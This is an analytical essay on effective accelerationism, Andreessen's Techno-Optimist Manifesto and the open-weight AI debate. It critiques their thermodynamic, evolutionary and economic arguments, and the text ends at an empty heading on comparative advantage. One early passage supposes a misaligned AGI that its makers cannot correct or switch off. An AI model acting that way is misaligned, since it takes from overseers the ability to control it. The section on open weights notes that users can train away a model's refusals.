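# Effective accelerationism, the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the case for open AI

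## What effective accelerationism, techno-optimism and open AI are

Effective accelerationism (usually shortened to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, and above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as free markets can drive it, and they oppose most government attempts to slow or restrict AI. Techno-optimism is the older and looser belief that technology is the main source of human welfare. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a combative version of it, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (from here on, the Manifesto), which became the best-known statement of the case for rapid technological progress. The dispute over open AI is about whether developers should publish their AI models for anyone to download or keep them behind a service that they control. Many people who want faster progress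 also want open models, but a person can consistently hold either view without the other.

### The beginnings of e/acc

The earliest known reference to the movement is a May 2022 newsletter by four people who signed with their Twitter handles: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. The first handle is a play on the name of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Beff Jezos introduced e/acc on Twitter that month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and later admitted that the announcement had been partly a joke. Some of his peers liked it and many were puzzled by it. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the technology industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

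On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a more serious text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which set out what they called a "physics-first view" of the movement's principles. Over the next year and a half, several well-known technology figures took up the label, some by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter names. The New Atlantis lists Andreessen among those whose attention the movement caught, along with Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. It is hard to tell how many people have ever belonged to the movement, since it has no membership and, as Studio Dirt notes, calls itself leaderless. Beff Jezos, with about 67,000 Twitter followers in late 2023, was its most recognisable figure. An informal Twitter poll of supporters found them split about evenly between left and right, but this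 is weak evidence of their politics because the poll covered only those who happened to answer on one platform.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The magazine supported this with a voice comparison by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, and said publication was in the public interest. Fortune (2023) described Verdon as the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware startup, and noted that the article could equally be called "doxing", the exposure of a person's identity against their will. The day after the Forbes article, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name, and on 29 December he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast as the creator of effective accelerationism.

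### Effective altruism and the worry about AI

The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some effective altruists, known as longtermists, give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. They think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. To them, even a small reduction in its probability is therefore worth a great deal of effort.

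Many longtermists worry about AI because they expect developers to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work. If such a system were more capable than its makers and pursued different goals, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Research on giving AI systems the goals that people intend is called alignment. Effective altruists have supported this research and urged AI companies to be careful about how fast they move. Others raised the concern first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to these risks in 2005, and a community concerned with them gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias and later the forum LessWrong.

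The subject was a niche interest for most of that time, until the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at the outset, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety on the "risk of extinction from AI". The New Atlantis presents e/acc as a reaction to the unusual sight of technologists worrying in public about their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm. That is a good explanation of why the movement grew in 2023, but not of why it started, since the first newsletter came out about half a year before ChatGPT, when the people e/acc set out to mock had very little public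 influence.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says that the public became aware of effective altruism through the rise and fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had championed it, and that "effective accelerationism" spread when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. The essay treats both philosophies as a thin disguise for impulses that Silicon Valley has always had.

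Supporters of e/acc use "decels" (decelerationists) as an insult for people who want AI slowed, and "doomers" for people who expect catastrophe from it. But e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord have both said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called such work valuable "reliability engineering". They object to fear as the main guide to policy, and to the power that regulators or a few companies might gain from it. Supporters of e/acc generally regard the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) as negligible, and add that if it were real, many competing developers would contain it better than a central authority could.

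### Andreessen's three texts of 2023

Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser (Shin, 2023), and later co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. His 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World" made him one of the industry's better-known writers.

The first of Andreessen's three AI texts, the nearly 7,000-word *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), appeared on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. It argues that intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about, that AI will extend everyone's intelligence, and that developing and spreading it is therefore a "moral obligation". Most of the essay responds to the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismisses the first four and accepts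 the fifth. He writes that the idea that AI might decide to kill people is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He brings openness into the argument when he warns that AI regulation would end up protecting a cartel of government-approved vendors against startups and open-source competitors.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) followed on 16 October. At about 5,200 words, it is shorter than the June essay and much broader. Andreessen mostly replaces the essay's question-and-answer form with a creed, written in one-sentence paragraphs that begin "We believe". He holds that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only source of growth that can last, and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. Crediting the philosopher Nick Land, he calls markets and technology together the "techno-capital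 machine", in which falling prices free up spending, new demand rewards new inventions, and the cycle repeats without end. AI takes up most of one section out of fifteen, but that section contains the sentence that drew the most attention, in which he calls preventable deaths caused by holding AI back "a form of murder". He later lists enemies, which he says are ideas and not people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

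Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and that its adherents are not utopians. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both claims a day after the manifesto's publication. Meyer has the stronger case on politics, at least, because the manifesto takes sides on questions that elections decide when it condemns universal basic income and names socialism and statism as enemies.

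The third text, a written statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum of 24 October, came eight days after the Manifesto. The forum was one of a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted to prepare lawmakers for regulating AI. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen and John Doerr Join Closed Senate Forum on AI* (2023) reported that it was the second in the series and was held behind closed doors, with 21 invited panellists and AI's promise for innovation as its theme. When the Manifesto appeared, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* pointed out that Schumer already listened to Andreessen and that he would be a star guest at the coming session. The Manifesto, however strange its style, therefore came from someone with direct access to the people who would write the rules.

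Andreessen's firm, a16z, still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a discussion its two founders recorded when the manifesto came out.

### How the Manifesto and e/acc are related

Newspapers have often treated effective accelerationism (e/acc) and techno-optimism as one thing. Both the Financial Times and the Süddeutsche Zeitung described the Manifesto as a statement of e/acc views, and there is plenty of evidence for that reading. Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. The Manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism that begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and also includes Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. It declares a belief in "accelerationism", which Andreessen defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological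 development". It also shares the movement's enthusiasm for energy use and its contempt for precaution.

The Manifesto never uses the name e/acc, and the two rest on different foundations. Verdon and his co-founders start from physics. They claim that life exists because it helps the universe spread energy out, and that civilisation should therefore grow and consume ever more of it. Andreessen starts from economics, with prices, productivity and comparative advantage, and his argument does not depend on the physics. An error in the thermodynamics would damage e/acc but would not affect the Manifesto's account of wages, so refuting either one does not refute the other.

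E/acc and the Manifesto also differ about whom progress is for. According to Studio Dirt's summary, e/acc wants to secure the survival of human consciousness and of any other consciousness that continued expansion might produce. This post-human strand has put off some potential allies. Andreessen sees machines as serving people. He writes that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is", and he hopes for a future with 50 billion people or more. An e/acc founder could consider a world run by artificial minds a success, but it would be hard to call it one by the standard of the Manifesto, which describes people as the "ultimate resource".

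Techno-optimism does not by itself commit anyone to acceleration. The statistician Nate Silver counted roughly 108 statements in the Manifesto and agreed with 84 percent of them, but he objected to its accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. Someone can believe that vaccines, electricity and cheap computing have done enormous good and still think that one technology calls for more care than the rest.

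### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The AI models widely used today consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. How open a model is depends on how much of it the developer releases.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to a service. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began rolling out in September 2026. OpenAI can refuse certain requests, cut off a customer or change the model at any time, and users cannot inspect the weights.

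An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify, within the terms of the licence. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, is an example. Its users need nobody's permission to keep using it, and they can train it further, for example to remove its refusals. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them. But the weights alone do not show how to make the model again, much as a finished program does not show its source code.

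In the strict sense, open-source AI means that the developer releases the weights together with the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled outsider to study how the model was made and build something equivalent. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with their training data and code as well as their weights. Few leading developers go this far, because training data is costly to assemble and can expose them to copyright claims. In everyday argument, however, "open source" usually means only open weights. The distinction matters because outsiders need the data and code to examine how a model was made, while access to the weights alone is enough to create the danger of irreversible misuse.

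### The chain of claims

Supporters of fast and open AI start from the claim that technological progress is good. E/acc bases this on the idea that the universe favours growth, while Andreessen argues that growth has made people richer and healthier. Supporters add that free markets produce progress faster than any planner or regulator could, and that AI can save lives, so every delay leads to deaths. They conclude that developers should build AI as fast as they can and release it openly, so that neither a government nor a handful of companies controls it. The Manifesto makes all of these points except the call for open release, and it does not mention open source. That call comes from the June essay's warning about cartels and from the wider movement. The argument also needs premises that its defenders seldom state. AI may not be like past technologies, even if those were good on balance,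 and a delay that leads to some deaths may prevent others if AI is dangerous. Open release needs a separate argument, because a company could build AI at full speed without releasing its weights.

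## The argument from physics and evolution

The claim that the universe favours growth comes from the July 2022 text *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (the Notes). Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who wrote it, describe it as quickly assembled point-form notes, and they give no argument for several of its steps.

The argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy tends to rise. Living things stay orderly by taking in free energy and giving off heat. *Techbro Theories Of Everything*, from emptywheel, gives the example of a plant, which absorbs concentrated energy from sunlight, uses it to build sugars and gives off infrared light. Entropy falls inside the plant but rises overall.

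### The steps in the Notes

Beff Jezos and bayeslord start with the claim that life arose by "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England. In this process, matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and uses that energy to preserve and copy itself. They think this shows that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Because copying multiplies the number of things that consume free energy, they regard biological evolution as a special case of the same principle.

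The Notes then present intelligence as the same process on a shorter timescale, because an organism that recognises patterns can find resources within its own lifetime, while evolution takes generations. They claim that consciousness appears once intelligence becomes large and layered enough. They also describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people. In a capitalist economy, they argue, meta-organisms compete for resources, which tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

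Effective accelerationists base their politics on this argument. They claim that markets with a lot of variety discover useful things better than central control does, and they cite a theorem from evolutionary biology in support. In their view, regulators try to simplify society so that they can steer it, which suppresses the variety society needs to adapt. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

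### The Crooks relation

The Notes derive dissipative adaptation from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines different results. As *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) explains, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds only to first order, that is, for small disturbances, whereas the relation that Christopher Jarzynski found in 1997 is exact for disturbances of any size. Gavin Crooks derived a more detailed version in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. This mix-up does not by itself harm the argument, but the content of Crooks's result matters a great deal to it.

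Physicists have tested the relation on RNA hairpins, short strands of RNA that fold back on themselves. An experimenter takes a folded hairpin in water at temperature T and pulls its ends apart on a fixed schedule. Water molecules jostle the strand, so the work W that the pull requires differs from run to run. The experimenter then starts with an unfolded strand and runs the schedule backwards. The free energy difference ΔF is the work that the pull would take if it were infinitely slow, and kT is the typical energy of the jostling. The Crooks relation is:

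P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

P_F(W) is the probability that pulling the strand apart takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse run gives the same amount back. The two probabilities are equal when W equals ΔF. When W exceeds ΔF by 5kT, P_F(W) is e⁵, or about 148, times P_R(−W). The excess, W − ΔF, is the dissipated work. According to *The Crooks relation and its connection to the detailed balance principle* (2010), the ratio of the two probabilities does not depend on the pulling schedule, which is why experimenters could use it to measure the free energy of RNA hairpins.

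This is presumably where the word "exponentially" in the Notes comes from. But the relation compares a process with its reverse, while the Notes use it to compare one future with another. A forest fire releases a great deal of heat, so it is astronomically more likely than smoke and ash turning back into a forest. We can't predict from this whether a particular forest will burn next summer. That depends on rainfall, lightning and careless campers, and the heat a fire would release does not make it more likely to start.

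### England's bound on the heat of self-replication

England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this kind of reasoning to living things. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, considered a container of food with one bacterium in it (state I) and the same container after the bacterium has divided (state II). Averaging over all the microscopic routes from I to II, he obtained a minimum for the entropy that the division must produce:

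Q/kT + ΔS ≥ −ln π(II → I)

Q is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in entropy inside the container, and π(II → I) is the probability that one of the two bacteria turns back into food within a single division time. That probability is tiny, so the minimum is large. In the 2013 journal version, England wrote the bound as ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which a replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which it reverts to its ingredients. A replicator that copies itself quickly and lasts a long time must therefore produce more entropy than a slow or fragile one.

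England calculated the minimum heat for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, and each lasts around 600 years in water, while the bacterium divides every 20 minutes. From these figures he estimated that irreversibility alone requires about 75kT of heat per bond, and that ordering the new cell adds at most 10kT. The measured heat is 220kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. He also considered an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of four years. Its minimum is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that copies it supplies about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction would need to supply 16, so it could not copy itself this way at that speed.

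These results limit which processes are possible but don't determine which of the permitted ones will happen. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's relation by another route in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) and noted the implication that a replicator which dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. But that is only a potential, because wasting more energy does not by itself give a bacterium more offspring. England found it remarkable that *E. coli* copies itself while releasing so little heat beyond the minimum required. This fits badly with the Notes, in which consuming free energy and converting it to entropy faster is "more optimal".

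Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that even the link between heat and growth is weaker than most readers think. In England's formula, δ is the rate at which a replicator turns back into the exact ingredients it came from, but real bacteria die and break down into something else. Kolchinsky also shows that no replicator can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. If a molecule readily fell apart into its ingredients unaided, the ingredients would also readily assemble unaided, and copying would no longer be the main source of new molecules. When he put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the bound, the minimum fell to 7.6kT for the whole bacterium. That is about 50 billion times smaller than England's estimate of the entropy the bacterium produces.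 The bound still holds in this case, but it is far too weak to explain anything about how bacteria grow.

### Dissipative adaptation

England's group did compare different futures in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), the paper that the Notes cite. They considered a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath and driven by an outside force, and asked which of two outcomes was more likely after a given time. They found that an outcome is more likely if more microscopic arrangements count as that outcome, if the energy barriers on the way to it are low, if its formation releases a lot of heat on average, and if the amount of heat varies little from one route to the next.

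They illustrated the effect of heat with a particle in the middle of three adjacent energy wells. An outside force periodically lowers the left-hand well and the barrier in front of it, which makes it easier for the particle to enter that well but no easier to leave. At the most favourable moment, a hop to the left is exp(ΔE/2kT) times as likely as a hop to the right, where ΔE is the height of the undisturbed barrier. With a barrier of 10kT, the ratio is again about 148. The hop to the left also releases heat of ΔE/2, while the hop to the right releases none. Intuitively, the particle that hops left loses the energy it would need to return.

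Heat and likelihood are linked so neatly in this model because Perunov and colleagues made going back equally easy from both sides. In a second model, with two routes between the same states, the transition became rarer as the heat released along the routes became more variable. They also point out that a system can release heat by repeatedly cycling through the same states, and that the paths with the greatest average dissipation are not necessarily the likely ones. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) describes the tendency as applying "given similar energy levels and similar kinetic accessibility". The Notes omit this condition, and without it the claim that the universe favours whatever captures the most free energy does not follow.

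The condition is hard to meet in practice. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs far more energy than one that does not, and it may shatter. The pieces then absorb very little. So even if a system has dissipated a lot of energy, what it becomes will not necessarily keep absorbing energy, let alone be alive.

Dissipative adaptation remains a reasonable scientific hypothesis. In simulations, driven systems have organised themselves in ways that depend on how they dissipated energy in the past. But its originators were cautious about how far it applied. Perunov, Marsland and England made only a plausibility argument for complicated matter, and the published version of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016) described the connection with biological evolution as a "possible analogy". Nautilus reported that England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded.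 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, by contrast, make consciousness a stage in their chain and predict that intelligent systems without it will be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. England's equations don't measure consciousness, so they don't support this prediction.

### From a Petri dish to the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but denies that it can support e/acc. The theory applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives work from outside. The Earth is such a system because the Sun drives it, but the universe as a whole is not, since as far as anyone knows nothing outside it can supply fresh free energy. The phrase "the universe favours" therefore applies the theory to a system that its assumptions exclude.

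Dissipation is also a poor guide to where life appears. Sunlight that reaches the Earth eventually leaves as heat whether or not a plant uses it first, although the amount varies somewhat because forests and deserts reflect different amounts of light. Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per unit of area as the Earth and has 0.38 times its radius, so the two planets take in and dissipate roughly the same total, but only the Earth has life. Chemistry and temperature explain the difference, and they enter the theory through the energy of each state and the barriers between states. Nobody can calculate those terms for a whole planet, so a biologist who wanted to predict whether a planet would develop life would still have to study its chemistry in detail and would get little help from the equation.

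The essay gives the example of black holes, which account for far more of the universe's entropy than stars do. Throwing a supply of nutrients into any realistic black hole formed from a star would create more entropy than feeding them to bacteria for any number of generations. If people ought to produce as much entropy as possible, they should throw everything they can into black holes.

A supporter of e/acc could fairly reply that nobody in the movement wants this. The Notes praise civilisations that convert free energy "to utility", and a black hole produces no utility for anyone. But the argument then loses its support from physics, because England's equations include heat, work and entropy but not utility. Beff Jezos and bayeslord start with matter that turns free energy into entropy and move to civilisations that turn it into utility, but they give no argument for treating the two as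 the same.

### Fisher's theorem

The case against central control draws on biology. In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which concerns fitness, the average number of offspring that a variant leaves. In a population with separate generations, natural selection raises mean fitness each generation by the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Variance measures how widely fitness differs across the population, and the additive genetic part, which offspring reliably inherit, comes from the separate effects of genes added together. The Notes give a simpler version, in which the rate of change is proportional to the variance, and conclude that a society must maintain variance to stay adaptable.

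Suppose two variants of a microbe are equally common and reproduce by simple copying. One has a fitness of 1.0 and the other 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the theorem predicts that mean fitness will rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since after one generation the fitter variant makes up 54.5 percent of the population and mean fitness is 1.109.

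The calculation does not depend on why the second variant is fitter. The variant may digest sugar more efficiently, or it may resist the antibiotic that would have saved a patient's life. Mean fitness rises by the same amount in both cases, because fitness measures only the microbe's reproduction and not its effects on anyone else.

Fisher's theorem also covers only the change that selection itself causes while the environment and the effects of the genes stay the same. Mutation, chance and changes in the surroundings can outweigh that gain, leaving a population's members worse off even as it adapts by Fisher's measure. If the microbes' waste lowered the fitness of both variants by 0.02 in the next generation, selection would still add 0.009, but mean fitness would fall from 1.1 to about 1.089.

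With suitable definitions, the mathematics also applies to an economy. If a company's "fitness" is the factor by which its sales grow each year, then average growth, weighted by sales, rises as faster-growing companies gain market share. But a company can grow because it makes a better product or because it dumps its waste in a river, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. To show that markets select for things that benefit people, a supporter would need economic evidence about how well prices reflect benefits and harms.

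Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. In the example, the fitter microbe makes up about 97 percent of the population after 20 generations, and the variance has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. Something similar happens when a successful company buys its rivals or drives them out of business. New companies can restore variety only if they can enter the market, which a competition authority may help them do. The Notes treat top-down control as the main threat to variance and overlook how much of it an unregulated market can destroy.

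### From what nature favours to what people should do

Even if the physics and biology were sound, the Notes would need another step to show that people have a duty to accelerate. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death. For most of human history, a large share of children died of natural causes, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop treating sick children.

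The same essay notes that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If the growth of civilisation were inevitable in that way, nobody would need a movement to promote it, and regulators could not stop it. But Beff Jezos and bayeslord object to regulators because they believe regulators can slow growth down. If people can choose between faster and slower growth, the tendency of the universe does not settle which they should choose, and they need some other reason to prefer one.

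The Notes contain the makings of a better argument. Their authors regard life and intelligence as a "very special state of matter" that is worth maintaining, and think that a civilisation which stops adapting and seeking new energy will eventually fail. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to want growth. This is ordinary reasoning from an end to a means, and Hume's objection does not apply to it, because it starts with a value. (Whether humans are part of what it would preserve is a separate question, since the authors profess no particular allegiance to biological life.)

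However, AI safety critics who fear extinction also want intelligent life to survive. They disagree with accelerationists about whether building AI as fast as possible makes this more likely. Thermodynamics does not settle that disagreement, because a civilisation that grew quickly and destroyed itself would capture less free energy in the long run than one that grew slowly and lasted. There are also options between acceleration and the "static equilibrium" that the Notes warn against. The March 2023 open letter, for example, asked only for a temporary pause.

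### Markets and planners

The best reply for the movement is to drop its claims about the universe and argue that markets adapt better than planners. The Notes give several reasons. Officials work with simple models of an economy that is too complicated and chaotic to predict. They never see all the relevant facts, and information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy. A corrupt or mistaken person at the top can damage everything below, whereas many independent decision-makers rarely all make the same mistake. Under competition, some people will try an idea that an official would have rejected, and others can copy it if it works.

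These are serious arguments, and none of them relies on dissipative adaptation or Fisher's theorem. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about scattered knowledge in the 1940s, decades before England's work, and a person who thinks the thermodynamics is nonsense can still find it convincing. Whether Hayek's argument holds depends on how markets and governments perform in practice.

This argument is stronger against planning an economy than against regulating a technology. Trial and error works when people can survive their errors and learn from them. If one company's mistake causes irreversible harm, other companies' better judgement will not undo it. The unpredictability that the Notes cite against officials also makes such a mistake harder for companies to foresee. Many rules also leave most of the variety in place. A requirement to test a product for a particular danger removes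 the versions that fail and leaves designers free to experiment with the rest. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that "over-regulating technologies suppresses variance", but "over-regulating" already means regulating too much, and they offer no way to tell how much is too much.

The argument from variety also applies to regulation. A footnote in the Notes describes a possible archipelago of "network states", communities organised online that would try out different forms of government and compete for members and capital. Some might choose strict rules for AI, and by the reasoning of the Notes, the other states should want to see how those rules turn out.

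## The argument from growth and markets

The Manifesto's case for speed is economic and goes well beyond Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. Andreessen claims that markets also spread the gains from technology to everyone and keep people employed at rising wages, no matter how capable machines become.

### The steps and their sources

Andreessen names three sources of growth: population growth, the use of natural resources, and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so he concludes that technology is the only "perpetual" source. He believes free markets direct technology best because planners lack information that is scattered across the economy, which is Hayek's "knowledge problem". Competition then lowers prices, and a lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product.

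Andreessen uses two further ideas to argue that technology won't hurt workers. The first is comparative advantage, under which even someone who is the best in the world at everything gains by buying most things from others, so there is always work for the less capable. The second is that employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds. Technology raises that value, and so raises wages. He also argues that job growth can continue forever because human wants are infinite.

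He supports only one of these claims with a number from economic research, William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. He names Hayek for the knowledge problem, David Ricardo for comparative advantage and Milton Friedman for infinite wants, but he cites no particular work and does not show that their ideas apply to AI. He gives no source for the three origins of growth or for the claim that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. For the claim that technology raises wages, he appeals only to "300 years of history". Some of the unsourced claims are close to textbook economics, but others are much stronger than anything economists have established.

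### Technology as the source of growth

Economists usually divide growth up with a method called growth accounting:

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1 − α)·g_L

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_K that of capital (machines, buildings and software) and g_L that of hours worked. The weight α is capital's share of national income, often about a third. The remaining growth, g_A, is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technological progress. If α is one third and output grows by 2 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and hours not at all, capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth and TFP for the other.

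Andreessen's list omits capital, but this barely weakens his conclusion. With the same technology and the same workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Robert Solow showed in 1956 that, for this reason, investment alone cannot keep output per person growing indefinitely, and most economists agree that long-run growth depends on technology.

It is less clear that technology can grow perpetually by itself. People have to come up with the ideas, and Andreessen accepts that more people bring more technological progress. If so, a shrinking population could eventually slow technology down as well. (He suggests that the world's population may already be falling, but it was growing by roughly 70 million a year when he wrote.) AI might solve this problem by doing the work of researchers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic models of this. In some of them,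 growth could in principle accelerate without limit, but the tasks and sectors that are hardest to improve hold it back. In a newer model, growth can explode despite these bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

A technology can also make a country permanently richer without making it grow faster forever. Fortune (2025) reported on a paper by Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, which used the light bulb as an example. Electric light raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but its effect on growth faded once almost everyone had it. Suppose AI makes an economy 10 percent more productive over ten years and then has no further effect. Growth would be about one percentage point higher during that decade, then return to its old rate. That would be a great success, but not the endless upward spiral the Manifesto describes. Baily and his co-authors thought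 a noteworthy rise in the level of productivity was the most likely outcome, though they saw a wide range of possibilities.

### What prices leave out

Hayek explained the knowledge problem in 1945 with the example of tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal, its price rises and users everywhere economise on it without needing to know why. A ministry rationing tin would have to find out who could most easily do without it, which only the users know. This is a good reason not to let officials decide which AI products companies should build.

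But a price reflects only the costs that buyers and sellers bear. Andreessen writes that in a market "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen", which ignores anyone outside the exchange. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. If a factory's smoke dirties the washing at a nearby laundry, the factory's prices do not include the damage, and it will produce more smoke than if it had to pay. Better information would not change this, because the owner may already know about the damage and have no reason to care.

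Hayek himself made this point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he gave factory smoke and noise as examples of harms that must be regulated by something other than the price mechanism. His argument against central planning is therefore compatible with rules that forbid companies from harming others or make them pay for the damage.

### The 2 percent estimate

Nordhaus, a Yale economist, published *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* in 2004. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the ordinary return on its capital. In Nordhaus's model, a producer finds a way to cut its costs, lowers its price by less than the saving and keeps the difference until rivals catch up. He estimated this difference from aggregate figures for American non-farm businesses between 1948 and 2001, rather than by following individual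 inventions.

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the bureau that published the paper, innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the social surplus (the value of an innovation beyond the cost of producing it). Nordhaus put the rate at which competition erodes their profits at about 20 percent a year. If an innovation is worth the same amount every year, the innovator's share of its whole value is:

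φ·r / (r + λ)

where φ is the initial share, λ the rate of erosion and r the rate at which people discount future value. With a discount rate of 9 percent, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2 percent, which is Nordhaus's estimate for the whole period.

Andreessen reports the estimate accurately, apart from some rounding. He calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", while 2.2 percent implies about 44 to 1. The larger problem is that the figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, most of it before the internet. It is weak evidence about a company with few competitors, which might keep a much larger share for much longer. Nordhaus's figures also bear on how much investors can expect to profit from new technology. In NBER's example, "new economy" firms gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. That would have made sense if they could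 keep 90 percent of the surplus they created, which is about forty times his estimate.

More importantly, the ratio does not show that a technology is beneficial. Suppose an invention creates a surplus of $100, of which the inventor keeps $2 and its users get $98. If it also does $150 of harm to people who neither make nor use it, society loses $50. The split between users and inventor is still 49 to 1, whatever the size of the harm, because the ratio measures only how they divide their gains.

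AI could plausibly harm the climate, for example. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) bases its conclusion on a combined model of the economy and the climate, in which AI speeds up growth by raising total factor productivity and automating tasks. Andreessen argues that nuclear power can supply almost unlimited energy without emissions, and that Americans emit less carbon per person than a century ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, and the American population has roughly tripled in that time. Technology can reduce environmental damage, as he says, but companies need a reason to choose cleaner technology when it costs more, such as a carbon tax or an emissions limit.

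If innovation is "philanthropic" because innovators keep only 2 percent of its benefits, the market is also likely to produce too little of it. A company will not spend $5 million on research that would create $100 million of benefits if it would keep only $2 million of them. Economists generally treat this as a market failure and use it to justify patents, prizes and public funding for science. *The returns from innovation* (2004), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog friendly to free markets, discussed the estimate in these terms and suggested that the desire for fame makes up for part of the underinvestment. The 2 percent figure therefore supports the techno-optimists' case for more innovation, but it is a poor argument for leaving innovation to the market.

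### Comparative advantage when machines are better at everything

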